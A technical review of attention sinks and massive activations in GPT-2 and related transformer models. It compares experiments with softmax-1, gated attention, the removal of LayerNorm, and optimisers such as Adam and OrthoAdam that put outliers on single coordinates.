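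This experiment distinguishes the no-op account from the idea that the first token stores something useful. An extra key with a value of zero cannot supply any information, yet it replaced the first token as the sink.

Sun and colleagues ran a similar comparison with GPT-2. They trained a standard model, one with a learned sink token in front of every text, and one in which each head had an extra learned key and value. After 50,000 steps and about 2 billion tokens, all three scored 3.04 on validation. They call this score perplexity, but a number this low is more likely the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

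The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) cites further evidence for the bias account, some of it weak. One study it describes found that the direction of the sink tokens' contribution to a head's output hardly changes from token to token. With a single sink this has to be true, because the contribution is always a positive number times the same value vector. The experiments that add an extra key are much more informative.

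The sink can act as both a no-op and a bias. If its value vector is exactly zero, attending to it only reduces the head's output. If the vector is small but not zero, the head also writes a little of that fixed vector, which later layers could learn to use. The near-zero values in GPT-2 suggest that reducing the output is the main effect, and the extra key with a value of zero shows that this effect is enough.

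### What happens when heads can attend nowhere

If heads use the first position because they cannot abstain, it should lose its role once they can. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested this with a small change to softmax that they call softmax-1:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (1 + sum of exp(s_im) over all m ≤ i)

The added 1 acts like an invisible token with a score of 0 and a value vector of zeros. If a head gives 40 tokens a score of −6 each, ordinary softmax still distributes 100% of its attention among them, while softmax-1 distributes only 9%.

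They trained pairs of models in the style of GPT-2 that differed only in this formula. In a model with 130 million parameters, about the size of GPT-2 small, the first token was the most attended in 53% of all combinations of head and attending token. With softmax-1, the figure was 2%. The first token's share of all attention fell from 46% to 4%. Pairs of other models gave similar results:

| Model | First token most attended, softmax | First token most attended, softmax-1 | Perplexity, softmax | Perplexity, softmax-1 |
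|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 60 million parameters | 48.9% | 2.1% | 31.9 | 31.6 |
| GPT-2 style, 130 million parameters | 52.7% | 2.4% | 22.9 | 22.7 |
| Llama 2 style, 130 million parameters | 10.5% | 1.6% | 17.4 | 17.2 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The models with softmax-1 had slightly lower perplexity, so having almost no sink did not measurably hurt their predictions. Kaul and colleagues also crossed softmax-1 with a changed optimiser, but the optimiser change mainly concerns the extreme coordinates. The paired runs are the best evidence for the no-op account in models of GPT-2's size and design, although they do not show what the sink does in OpenAI's own weights.

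Kaul and colleagues conclude that a good model does not need attention to concentrate on the first token. This is consistent with Ran-Milo's theorem, which covers only forms of attention whose weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount. The theorem does not apply to softmax-1 because its total can approach zero. Ran-Milo also proves that a model can solve the trigger task perfectly without a sink if it replaces softmax with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not normalise the rest. Guo and colleagues found that ReLU attention learned both the ordinary predictions and the copying in the Bigram-Backcopy task without developing a sink.

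To investigate why the sink forms at the first position, Kaul and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style model without position embeddings. The first token was still the most attended in 20% of cases, compared with 33% in an equally short run with position embeddings. GPT-2 small's sink depends heavily on its first position embedding, but a model can evidently develop a sink without one. Ran-Milo and colleagues likewise note that each part of GPT-2's circuit is dispensable, since models without that part also develop sinks.

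The other experiment removed the causal mask among the first ten tokens, so that every token could attend to all ten, and adjusted the loss so that the model could not score well by looking ahead. A sink still formed, but at the fifth token. This supports the view that a sink needs a position that every token can attend to, and that it normally forms at the first position because that is the only one. The result comes from a single trained model, and nothing explains why the sink formed at the fifth token rather than, for example, the third.

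*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) instead reports sinks on a whole group of tokens at the start, in small two-layer attention networks where all tokens could attend to that group. Those networks had no position embeddings, so they may have been unable to single out one token in the group. GPT-2-style models can learn a distinctive embedding for one position, which might explain why Kaul and colleagues saw only one sink.

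Several designs remove the sink at larger scales. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with a sigmoid function, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 regardless of the others. Without normalisation, no sinks formed in models of up to 1 billion parameters. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps softmax but multiplies the head's result by a learned gate:

output_i = gate(x_i) × (sum of a_ij · v_j over all j ≤ i)

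The gate depends on the attending token's own vector x_i and is often close to zero, so a head can output almost nothing without changing where it attends. Models with this gate had no attention sink after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. They also performed better than models without it, but the lack of a sink may not be the reason, because the gate also adds a nonlinear step between the value and output matrices, which the paper identifies as a separate source of the improvement.

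Ran-Milo cites two other designs. Softpick replaces softmax with a rectified version and reportedly produces no sinks or massive activations. Threshold differential attention also aims for sparse attention without sinks. All these designs let a head write almost nothing without attending to a dummy target, which softmax alone does not allow.

### Protection against over-mixing

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) offers another explanation, based on the whole network, arguing that sinks keep deep models from "over-mixing". Attention averages information from different tokens, and if many layers do this strongly, the tokens' vectors become more and more alike. Sinks slow this process by making some heads inactive.

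A simplified calculation shows how quickly mixing can add up. Suppose every layer moves each vector a fraction m of the way towards the average of all vectors. Each layer then multiplies the differences between tokens by 1 − m. With m = 0.2, 7% of the original difference is left after 12 layers. If sinks reduce m to 0.05, 54% is left. Real models add attention's output to the residual stream and have MLPs, which can restore differences, so these numbers are only illustrative.

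The paper's demonstration changes the input vector of the second token and follows the effect on other tokens through the network, with and without a sink token. A sink limits how far such a change spreads, as the formula at the start of this section predicts, because a head with most of its attention on the first position passes on little from anywhere else.

Over-mixing should be worse in deeper models and longer texts, so sinks should be stronger there. This loosely fits the models that Kaul and colleagues trained with ordinary softmax, where the first token was the most attended in 49% of cases at 60 million parameters and in 65% at 1.4 billion. But the larger models also differed in width and training length, so the trend cannot isolate the effect of depth.

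Over-mixing cannot fully explain sinks, because Guo and colleagues and Ran-Milo both found them in models with a single attention layer, where repeated mixing is impossible. The no-op account can explain sinks in both these models and deep ones. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 blocks, sinks may have formed for both reasons. The softmax-1 runs cannot separate the two, because a head that can attend to no position can also avoid mixing.

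One could separate the two explanations by training models of different depths on a task where the number of useful heads stays the same. If sinks still grew with depth, over-mixing would better explain the growth.

### What a sink costs

Even if a sink is useful, it has side effects. The clearest one in GPT-2 small is that it makes attention patterns harder to read. Vig and Belinkov had to discard more than half of all attention before they could study grammar. When they measured how widely heads spread the rest, they also excluded tokens that gave the first position over 90% of their attention, because the small remainder would have had too much influence on the measurement.

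Sinks also seem to take up capacity. In the replica of GPT-2 medium, Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text, including most of the neurons with the largest weights. Training penalised large weights, so keeping them must have helped the model. If the model had another way to switch heads off, it might have used those neurons for something else, but the counts alone don't prove this.

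Compression is a third problem. When Kaul and colleagues used a basic method to store each of GPT-2 small's weights in 4 bits, its perplexity rose from 37.8 to 4,456. The attention pattern is not the only cause, since extreme values and large weights also make a model hard to compress. GPT-2 small mostly avoids the collapse that occurs when the first tokens drop out of a model's memory, because it has no position embeddings beyond the 1,024th token.

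*Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) connects sinks to a failure in which models break down when they have to repeat one token many times. In many newer models, the first token stands out because it attends only to itself. A later token preceded only by copies of itself looks much the same, because averaging identical value vectors gives that same vector. The model can therefore process the copies like first tokens and treat them as sinks.

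GPT-2 small should be less vulnerable to this because it adds a different position embedding to each copy, so the copies have different value vectors, and because its sink depends on the embedding of the first position. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, but one could fill the context with a single repeated word and check whether coordinate 447 reaches the thousands anywhere after the first position.

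## Does the model need the huge values, or only the attention pattern?

Later layers adapt during training to the huge values at the first position, so deleting those values afterward can ruin the model's predictions. But some other training setups produce models that predict about as well and still have an attention sink, without the huge values.

The best-known deletion experiment is by Sun and colleagues. They ran LLaMA2-7B up to the end of layer 2, where its massive activations first appear, set four values to zero, and then ran the remaining layers as usual. They did the same after layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B. For comparison, they also tried replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts.

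| Model | Massive activations | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Set to their averages | 5.47 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to zero | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Set to their averages | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on these tasks, so the models without massive activations performed at about chance. Zeroing the same number of typical values made no difference. Replacing the massive activations with their averages worked as well as keeping the real values, so the model does not need any information about the text that the exact values carry. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed but indispensable biases.

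Zeroing a massive activation also changes every other coordinate that later layers read, so "indispensable" is too strong a conclusion from the result. If the other coordinates at GPT-2 small's first position have a standard deviation of 5, for example, deleting the value of 3,000 would make everything else, including the traces of the first word, about 20 times larger when it reaches the next layer. The later layers never received such a vector in training. The collapse therefore shows that they are fitted to the massive activations, but not whether a model could have learned to work without them.

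Sun and colleagues did not run this test on GPT-2. They cite Kovaleva and colleagues (2021), who found a few unusually large LayerNorm weights in GPT-2 and saw performance collapse after setting them to zero. Timkey and van Schijndel saw a negligible effect from their ablations, but they hid only one coordinate at a time and only in the last four layers.

*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a gentler way to remove the huge values from a trained model. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, a single coordinate of the first token's vector controls whether an MLP writes the massive activations. Lowering this coordinate from its normal value of 8.81 to −7.5 or below removes the massive activations, and the first token's share of attention in the next layer falls from 89% to about 46%. So the huge values account for about half of the sink in that layer. GPT-2 small also kept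 half of its sink when Ran-Milo and colleagues skipped all its MLPs.

### GPT-2 with a built-in sink

Training a model without massive activations is a fairer test than deleting them afterwards. Sun and colleagues compared the three small GPT-2 models that reached the same validation score of 3.04. The standard model developed massive activations, and so did the one with a learned sink token in front of every text. The model with an extra learned key and value in every head didn't develop them, and its largest values grew gradually from layer to layer.

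However, the attention pattern remained. Most attention in the third model went to the extra key, even in the first layer. GPT-2 could evidently work without the massive activations, but its heads still attended heavily to a fixed target when they had one.

Sun and colleagues also tried three other additions, and massive activations appeared with all of them:

- an extra key and value fixed at zero, which is equivalent to softmax-1
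- an extra learned number at the end of each query and key
- a learned constant added to each head's output

The last result suggests that heads don't use the first position only to add a constant to their output. If they did, supplying that constant directly should have made the massive activations unnecessary. A constant doesn't let a head copy less from other tokens, which the no-op account says heads need to do.

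The softmax-1 result is harder to explain, because softmax-1 nearly eliminated the sink in Kaul and colleagues' GPT-2-style models. Together, the two results suggest that a GPT-2 can have massive activations without much of a sink, although the results come from different training runs.

Evidence from much larger models supports the result for learned keys. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has learned sinks built into its attention. They found neither attention sinks nor massive activations on real tokens. Some coordinates were still unusually large at nearly every token, so those offsets must have another cause.

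### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

In the standard account of GPT-2's sink, LayerNorm turns a huge value into a nearly constant key. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* makes it possible to see what happens to the sink when that step is gone. The method replaces LayerNorm's standard deviation σ with a constant s:

FakeLN(x)_c = g_c · (x_c − μ) / s + b_c

The constant is the average standard deviation at that point in the network at the time of the replacement. Subtracting the mean and applying the gain and bias are linear steps, so they can stay.

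Replacing every LayerNorm at once damages the model beyond repair, so the researchers replaced them one at a time while fine-tuning on OpenWebText. They first split each attention LayerNorm into two copies, one for queries and keys and one for values, which gives GPT-2 small 37 LayerNorms in total. They replaced the MLP LayerNorms first, one every two training steps, then those for queries and keys, those for values and the final one. All 37 had been replaced after 104 training steps, and fine-tuning continued to step 300, or about 157 million tokens.

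| GPT-2 small | Loss on OpenWebText | Loss on filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.101 | 2.790 |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 3.013 | 2.811 |
| Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | 3.080 | 2.876 |

Fine-tuning alone improves the OpenWebText loss, so the fair comparison is between the fine-tuned models with and without LayerNorm. Removing LayerNorm raises the loss by 0.067, which makes perplexity about 7% higher. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap, so LayerNorm seems to contribute a little.

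The effect on the first position is much larger. In GPT-2 Medium, the length of the first-position vector normally jumps to about 3,600. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500 in every layer, similar to other tokens. This makes sense, because dividing by a constant doesn't limit the size of the values the next layer reads. If s is 10, a value of 3,000 reaches the next layer as 300, about ten times the maximum with LayerNorm.

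Most of the sinks survived, although the vector became at least seven times shorter. The paper counts the heads in which the first token receives at least 30% of the attention, and their share fell from 55.3% to 45.3%, probably also in GPT-2 Medium.

Part of this levelling was imposed. To keep fine-tuning stable, the researchers added a penalty to the loss:

penalty = λ · average of (σ − σ̂)²

The penalty covers every token, but its target σ̂ is the average over ordinary tokens, excluding first positions and end-of-text tokens. The penalty therefore pushes the first position towards the level of the others. Two observations suggest that the penalty isn't the whole explanation. It applies only just before the final LayerNorm, after the last block has normally cancelled the massive values, so it can affect the middle layers only indirectly. The norms also levelled out in runs without the penalty.

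The experiment shows that sinks can persist without an unusually long first-position vector, but not whether they still depend on a few dominant coordinates. A vector of length 400 could have most of that length in one coordinate or spread over all 1,024. The experiment also started from weights that already contained a sink, so it gives little evidence about whether one would form without LayerNorm.

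GPT-2 Medium also became overconfident, with the average entropy of its predictions falling from 2.86 to 2.53. GPT-2 XL did well on most texts, but three out of 10,000 raised its average loss on the unfiltered Pile to 130, with the loss on single tokens reaching 5 million. All three contained tokens or token sequences missing from the fine-tuning data. A divisor that adapts to each token may be most useful on unusual inputs like these.

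### A separate vector for the first position

GPT-2 small's largest value can shrink even with LayerNorm in place. When training continued from OpenAI's released weights, it fell from 3,000 to about 1,000. The reason is unclear, because the optimizer started from scratch and the data also changed. Every training sample now began with a new document, and tokens could not attend across document boundaries.

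A value of 1,000 is still more than enough for the mechanism, because LayerNorm's output is almost the same for 1,000 as for 3,000. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw a similar decline in a 7-billion-parameter model, whose largest value fell from 3,818 to 1,848 when they doubled its training from 100 to 200 billion tokens. Their sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are, rose from 46.0% to 63.3%, and perplexity improved from 10.1 to 9.5.

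A more radical change to GPT-2 overwrites the first position's residual stream after each block's MLP with a vector of 768 numbers learned for that block, so the MLPs no longer prepare that position. In a model trained from scratch this way on OpenWebText, the values at the first position stayed between −3 and 3, but later tokens still gave that position a substantial share of their attention. The model's loss fell below 3 within 14 billion tokens.

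Such small values are enough because LayerNorm preserves only the relative sizes of the coordinates. The learned vectors were sparse, with a few coordinates much larger than the rest. If one coordinate is 3 and the others are around 0.01, LayerNorm turns the 3 into about 27.6, almost exactly the value it produces from 3,000 in the ordinary model.

This suggests why the ordinary model needs values in the thousands. Its blocks can only add to the residual stream, so the easiest way to get rid of the first word's content is to add something much larger. A vector that overwrites the stream removes that content directly, so it would not need to be so large. On this reading, GPT-2's heads use the direction of the first-position vector, and the vector is large only because the blocks must produce that direction by addition.

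The ordinary models trained for comparison were unstable, which seriously weakens the experiment. The first diverged at around 8 billion tokens, and two more runs that branched off from a checkpoint at about 6 billion also diverged. As they failed, their largest activations rose sharply and attention to the first position declined. The cause could be a bug, an unsuitable learning rate or an unlucky start, so the runs can't show that a separate vector makes training from scratch better or more stable. In the pair of runs that started from OpenAI's weights, the loss changed similarly with and without the learned vectors.

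### The case for rescaling

Qiu and colleagues argue that extreme values are necessary because they shrink the other coordinates during normalisation. They call this "outlier-driven rescaling" and see the same effect in softmax, where a large score for one token reduces the weights of the rest.

Their main interest is in "residual sinks", coordinates that are large at nearly every token. These resemble GPT-2's broad offsets more than its value of 3,000 at the first position. The newer models they study use RMSNorm, which is LayerNorm without the subtraction of the mean. Suppose that a vector has d coordinates, one of which has the outlier value m, and that the others have a combined length r. If the learned gain is close to zero for the outlier and 1 for the rest, the output has length

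√d · r / √(r² + m²)

The length is √d with no outlier, 71% of that when m equals r, and 32% when m is three times r. The outlier almost disappears from the output, but it controls how strongly the next layer responds to everything else. Consistent with this, Qiu and colleagues found learned gains as low as 0.006 on outlier coordinates, compared with an average of about 1.

They then trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and restricted the outliers in various ways. Clipping replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. Dynamic Tanh replaces normalisation with a curve that squashes each coordinate separately, so one coordinate can't shrink another.

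| Version | Largest value | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Clipped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Clipped at 100 or at 10 | – | Training diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, clipped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and gated normalisation | 430 | 1.951 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 73 | 2.216 |

The standard design trains badly when its outliers are kept below 100. But once a gate lets heads reduce their output directly, a limit of 10 raises the loss by only 0.003. This suggests that attention is the main reason the standard model needs large values. The best result in the table comes from adding a second gate after each normalisation step, which also reduces the outliers. On this evidence, models still need a way to rescale their vectors, but extreme values are only one way to do it. Qiu and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and recommend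 gates as a replacement.

It is uncertain how well the theory fits GPT-2 small. A coordinate that only rescales the others should have a very small gain, but coordinate 138 has an unusually large one before many of the MLPs. Coordinate 447 does shrink the rest of the first-position vector, but attention heads also use it directly to form the key, so it contributes to the output as well as rescaling it. Removing LayerNorm from the finished GPT-2 only slightly worsens its performance, which suggests that token-by-token rescaling matters little by then. Rescaling could still stabilise training, because the fine-tuning that removed LayerNorm started from a model that had already trained successfully.

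### Changing one without the other

Sun, Canziani and colleagues found several training setups that remove massive activations but keep attention sinks, so sinks do not require the activations. They trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the setup at a time.

| Version | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
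| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation of each part's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Same, but with inputs normalised only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| One gate per head, dependent on the current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| One fixed gate per head | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

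Normalising each layer's output before it enters the residual stream prevents any layer from adding values in the thousands at once. One version also normalises the inputs used to compute queries and keys, but not those used for values. Its largest activation was 92, too small to count as a massive activation by the usual definition, but the sink ratio barely changed. Using Dynamic Tanh raised the ratio.

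The last row shows the opposite pattern. When the loss ignored predictions early in the text, the largest value grew tenfold while the sink ratio fell to 13.0%, so a huge value evidently doesn't guarantee a sink. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby tokens by letting them ignore distant ones, and that this helps less when a model only has to predict tokens that follow a long context.

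Experiments with gates show that massive activations and attention sinks are still connected in practice. A gate that responds to the current vector nearly eliminated both, while a fixed gate left most of the sinks and reduced the largest activation by about half. Only the responsive gate gives a head another way to reduce its output when that output isn't useful.

Dynamic Tanh made predictions much worse for Qiu and colleagues but not for Sun, Canziani and colleagues. The learning rate may explain part of this difference. Qiu and colleagues trained their standard model with a peak rate of 0.0043, about 14 times the 0.0003 that Sun, Canziani and colleagues used. But Qiu and colleagues' plain Dynamic Tanh model converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried, so their comparison changed both the normalisation and the learning rate. Normalisation and its outliers may matter mainly for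 training at high learning rates, in which case both results would be correct.

Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, also report that sinks and large values change independently, but their evidence is much weaker. They trained models with about a million parameters on a synthetic retrieval task, with three random seeds per design. Adding a gate to attention cut the average largest value from 74.9 to 36.2, while the first token's share of attention fell only from 31.6% to 26.1%. That share had ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% between seeds of the ungated model, so we can learn little from the small drop. Even the ungated model's average largest value was below 100, the usual minimum for a massive activation.

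The one large effect on the sink came from computing the loss on only the final answer instead of every token. The first token's share of attention fell to 4.9%, and retrieval was no worse. But the average largest value also fell, from 74.9 to 26.2, so this change did not separate the sink from the huge values.

Rizwan and colleagues also cite an experiment from *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* on a model with 15 billion parameters. A gate on the value vectors reduced the average largest activation from 1,053 to 125 and the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 29.7%. The gate therefore weakened both, but it had a much greater effect on the activations. Rizwan and colleagues describe the sink as "almost untouched", which understates its loss of more than a third of its attention.

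## Why do the extreme values fall on single coordinates?

The most likely cause is Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Adam scales the update of each weight separately, which makes the coordinate axes special even though the architecture barely distinguishes them from other directions. LayerNorm's gains also act on one coordinate at a time, and in some experiments they seem to be enough to produce outliers without Adam.

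A vector can be long without having a large coordinate. The first-position vector of GPT-2 small has a length of about 3,000 in the middle blocks. If it pointed in a random direction, a typical coordinate would have a magnitude of around 108. Rotating the stream leaves the model's outputs unchanged, so putting nearly all of that length on coordinate 447 has no obvious benefit.

### A test for special axes

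Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the 768 coordinates of one vector, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it is

kurtosis = (average over c of (x_c − μ)⁴) / σ⁴

Elhage and colleagues use kurtosis to test for a privileged basis. If a model's features point in random directions, each feature adds something like a set of normally distributed numbers to the coordinates. Sums of such numbers are also normally distributed, so the kurtosis should be 3. A higher kurtosis means that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that they aren't, because features aligned with the axes could happen to have normally distributed values.

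The fourth power makes kurtosis very sensitive to one large value. If 767 coordinates have a standard deviation of 5, setting the last one to 30 gives a kurtosis of only about 4.3. Setting it to 300 gives about 520, and 3,000 gives about 763, close to the maximum of 766 for a vector of this length. With three equally extreme coordinates, the maximum is about 254, so a lower kurtosis can also mean more outliers.

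### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding errors

Elhage and colleagues studied a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 residual stream coordinates. In a test batch of about 131,000 tokens, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that exceeded 6 in magnitude at least once. Kurtosis was far above 3 in every part of the network they plotted, but dropped to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same vectors.

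The first possible cause tested was LayerNorm. A modified version doesn't subtract the mean and has one learned gain for all coordinates, so it works identically in any rotated set of axes. A model trained with this version performed just as well as one with standard LayerNorm, and the tails of its activations were as heavy or slightly heavier. Outliers therefore don't require a separate gain for each coordinate.

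Elhage and colleagues also tested whether rounding could explain the pattern. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, and a small number loses digits when it is added to a large one. Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had speculated that a model might keep large values in their own coordinates to protect the small ones. Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the residual stream of the finished model and adjusted its matrices to compensate. The loss, about 3.02, rose slightly, by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. The finished model therefore gains practically nothing from having its large values on single coordinates.

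Rounding could still matter during training, when gradients also vary enormously in size. To test this, they trained two models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, one with the same rotation everywhere and one with a different rotation each time a layer read from the stream or wrote to it. Both models learned as well as the ordinary model and had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream.

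The vectors that reach the layers after the shared rotation were about as heavy-tailed as in the ordinary model, but with independent rotations only slight tails remained, mostly in early layers. So the outliers follow the axes in which the weights are stored, regardless of the residual stream's own axes. A single layer only weakly favours its axes, and large outliers appear when all layers share the same ones.

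This pointed to Adam, the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes of the weights. But Elhage and colleagues reached that conclusion by elimination and never trained a model with a different optimiser, so they left open the possibility of an unidentified mechanism. They also averaged kurtosis over all tokens, so their results mainly describe ordinary tokens rather than the first position.

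### How Adam differs from gradient descent

Plain gradient descent changes each weight w in proportion to its gradient g, the slope of the loss with respect to that weight:

w ← w − η · g

The learning rate η is the same for every weight. Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and uses both:

w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε)

The constant ε is usually 0.00000001 and prevents division by zero.

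Suppose we train two copies of a model, one of which starts with its residual stream rotated. Under gradient descent, the gradients and updates rotate in the same way, so the copies stay equivalent throughout training. Under Adam they diverge, because dividing each entry by its own √v gives a different result in rotated axes.

That difference allows Adam to favour the axes, but it doesn't explain why large values end up there. A made-up example suggests one reason. Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.001 at every step, while a second has a gradient that swings randomly around zero by about 0.1. For the first weight, m and √v are both 0.001, so Adam moves it by the full learning rate at each step. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees mixes the steady signal with the noise. Both weights then have a steady gradient of about 0.0007 and noise of about 0.07, and Adam follows the steady signal about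 70 times more slowly. Gradient descent follows it at the same speed before and after the rotation.

A signal that is the same in every text, such as the one that builds GPT-2's first-position vector, would therefore grow fastest if it had a coordinate to itself. This mechanism is plausible, but the experiments on optimisers have not established it. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) splits each change in kurtosis into terms with different powers of the learning rate. It finds that the higher-order terms drive the increase, so the size of the steps matters as well as their direction.

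This account does not explain why the outliers are coordinates 138, 378 and 447 in particular. Adam treats all 768 axes alike, and renumbering them would not affect training, so these positions must have resulted from the random starting weights or some other chance event in the training run. Another GPT-2 small trained from a different seed would presumably have its outliers on other coordinates. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) likewise describes the emergence of these values as stochastic.

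### Changing the optimiser

The missing experiment takes little compute with a small model. One test trained a 12-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Momentum averages recent gradients but, unlike Adam, doesn't rescale each weight's update separately. The excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps but reached the same loss, so poor training can't explain the difference.

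This is the strongest direct evidence that Adam puts the outliers on single coordinates, although it comes from a tiny model trained on very simple text. Gradient descent doesn't favor the coordinate axes, so the chance of an outlier landing on one is negligible, but it also doesn't move existing outliers off them. A model that switched from Adam to gradient descent halfway through training would therefore probably keep its outliers.

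Kaul and colleagues got similar results with GPT-2-style models of 130 million parameters:

| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |

RMSProp rescales the update to each weight as Adam does but doesn't average the gradient, and it still produced outliers. The two gradient descent models trained for eight times as long, which is why the one with momentum has the best perplexity. However, all four models used softmax-1, which lets a head attend to nothing, and so had almost no attention sink. These results therefore don't show whether gradient descent would prevent the huge values at the first position of an ordinary GPT-2.

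He and colleagues reduced Adam's influence more gradually. Lower learning rates gave smaller outliers, and so did a larger ε. If a weight has a steady gradient of 0.000001, Adam with the usual ε moves it by 99% of the learning rate. With an ε of 0.00001, the step falls to about 9%, and for such small gradients Adam behaves much like gradient descent. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this change brought the peak kurtosis below 10, but the model learned noticeably more slowly.

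Their definition of kurtosis differs from the one above. They first calculate the typical size of each coordinate over many tokens and then compare the coordinates, without subtracting the mean. The minimum kurtosis is 1, so their figures cannot be compared with those of Kaul and colleagues.

### Turning small gradients into steady growth

Guo and colleagues propose a reason why Adam makes the first-position vector so long. They write the start token's vector as s·u + r, where u is the direction that attracts attention, r is everything else, and s is the size of the part along u. Both u and r have length 1, and ρ is their dot product. After normalisation, the attention score is proportional to

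(s + ρ) / √(s² + 2sρ + 1)

This approaches 1 as s grows, so increasing an already large s has almost no effect on the score. Its slope falls roughly as 1/s³, so a tenfold increase in s makes the gradient about a thousand times smaller. The attention sink also gets stronger during training, which leaves less loss to remove. Together, these effects make the gradient on s shrink at least as fast as log t / (√t · s³), where t is training time.

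Under gradient descent, s would then grow roughly as the eighth root of training time, so doubling s would take about 256 times as many steps. Adam divides the gradient by a running average of its size. If the gradient shrinks slowly and keeps its sign, the result stays close to 1 and s increases by about the same amount at every step. In a simulation with this gradient formula, s grew linearly with Adam and stayed small with gradient descent.

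They also tested the idea on Bigram-Backcopy, the toy task in which heads must sometimes copy a character and otherwise do nothing. In three-layer models trained with Adam, the length of the start token's vector grew linearly. With gradient descent, the attention sink remained but the vector was no longer unusually long. Replacing softmax with ReLU attention also prevented the growth, even with Adam, so Adam alone is not enough to cause it.

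OLMo-7B shows the same linear growth at a realistic scale, with the length of the first token's vector in the 25th layer increasing over about 449,000 training steps. This agrees with the prediction but can't confirm that Adam is the cause, because nobody trained a second OLMo without it.

Guo and colleagues present the mechanism as a possible explanation, and it concerns the vector's size more than its placement. Their simulation gives s its own parameter. In a real model, the direction u depends on thousands of weights and could point anywhere, so the calculation assumes the alignment that the kurtosis experiments are meant to explain.

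Normalisation is essential to this account because it lets s grow without overwhelming the next layer. He and colleagues found some support for this by removing normalisation from the main path of the network. To keep training stable, they scaled down what each layer adds to the stream and normalised only the queries and keys. In models with 7 billion parameters trained with Adam, the average kurtosis exceeded 600 with ordinary normalisation but never passed 10 in the redesigned version, with about the same loss. Normalisation without learned gains still produced outliers, and had the highest kurtosis of all the variants they compared. So even with Adam, a model can avoid most outliers if its architecture changes enough.

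### OrthoAdam and the link to attention sinks

Kaul and colleagues wanted to keep Adam's speed without its preference for the axes. Their optimiser, OrthoAdam, multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation Q, calculates Adam's update there and then rotates the update back:

ḡ = Q · g,  update = Qᵀ · Adam(ḡ)

They combined it with softmax-1 in a four-way comparison of GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters:

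| Version | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Largest value, first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 514.9 | 141.5 | 7,018 | 22.9 |
| Softmax-1 | 175.4 | 144.2 | 1,134 | 22.7 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 4,285 | 23.1 |
| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 318 | 22.8 |

Kurtosis and the largest value are averages over all layers. Perplexity hardly changes, so the model can predict text about as well without either kind of outlier.

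At ordinary tokens, kurtosis depends mostly on the optimiser. OrthoAdam cut it from 141.5 to 20.2, while softmax-1 made no difference. This fits the moderate offsets that GPT-2 has at nearly every token. At the first token, softmax-1 had the larger effect, but it only reduced kurtosis to about the level of other tokens. OrthoAdam alone left the first token's values in the thousands. Guo and colleagues' account would predict this, because a rotated Adam still turns small gradients into full-sized steps.

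Kaul and colleagues conclude that attention sinks and outliers are unrelated and need separate solutions. The comparison supports this for ordinary tokens, where outliers remain without a sink, but contradicts it for the first token. If the two were unrelated there, adding softmax-1 to OrthoAdam should have changed little, but it lowered kurtosis from 446.4 to 10.1.

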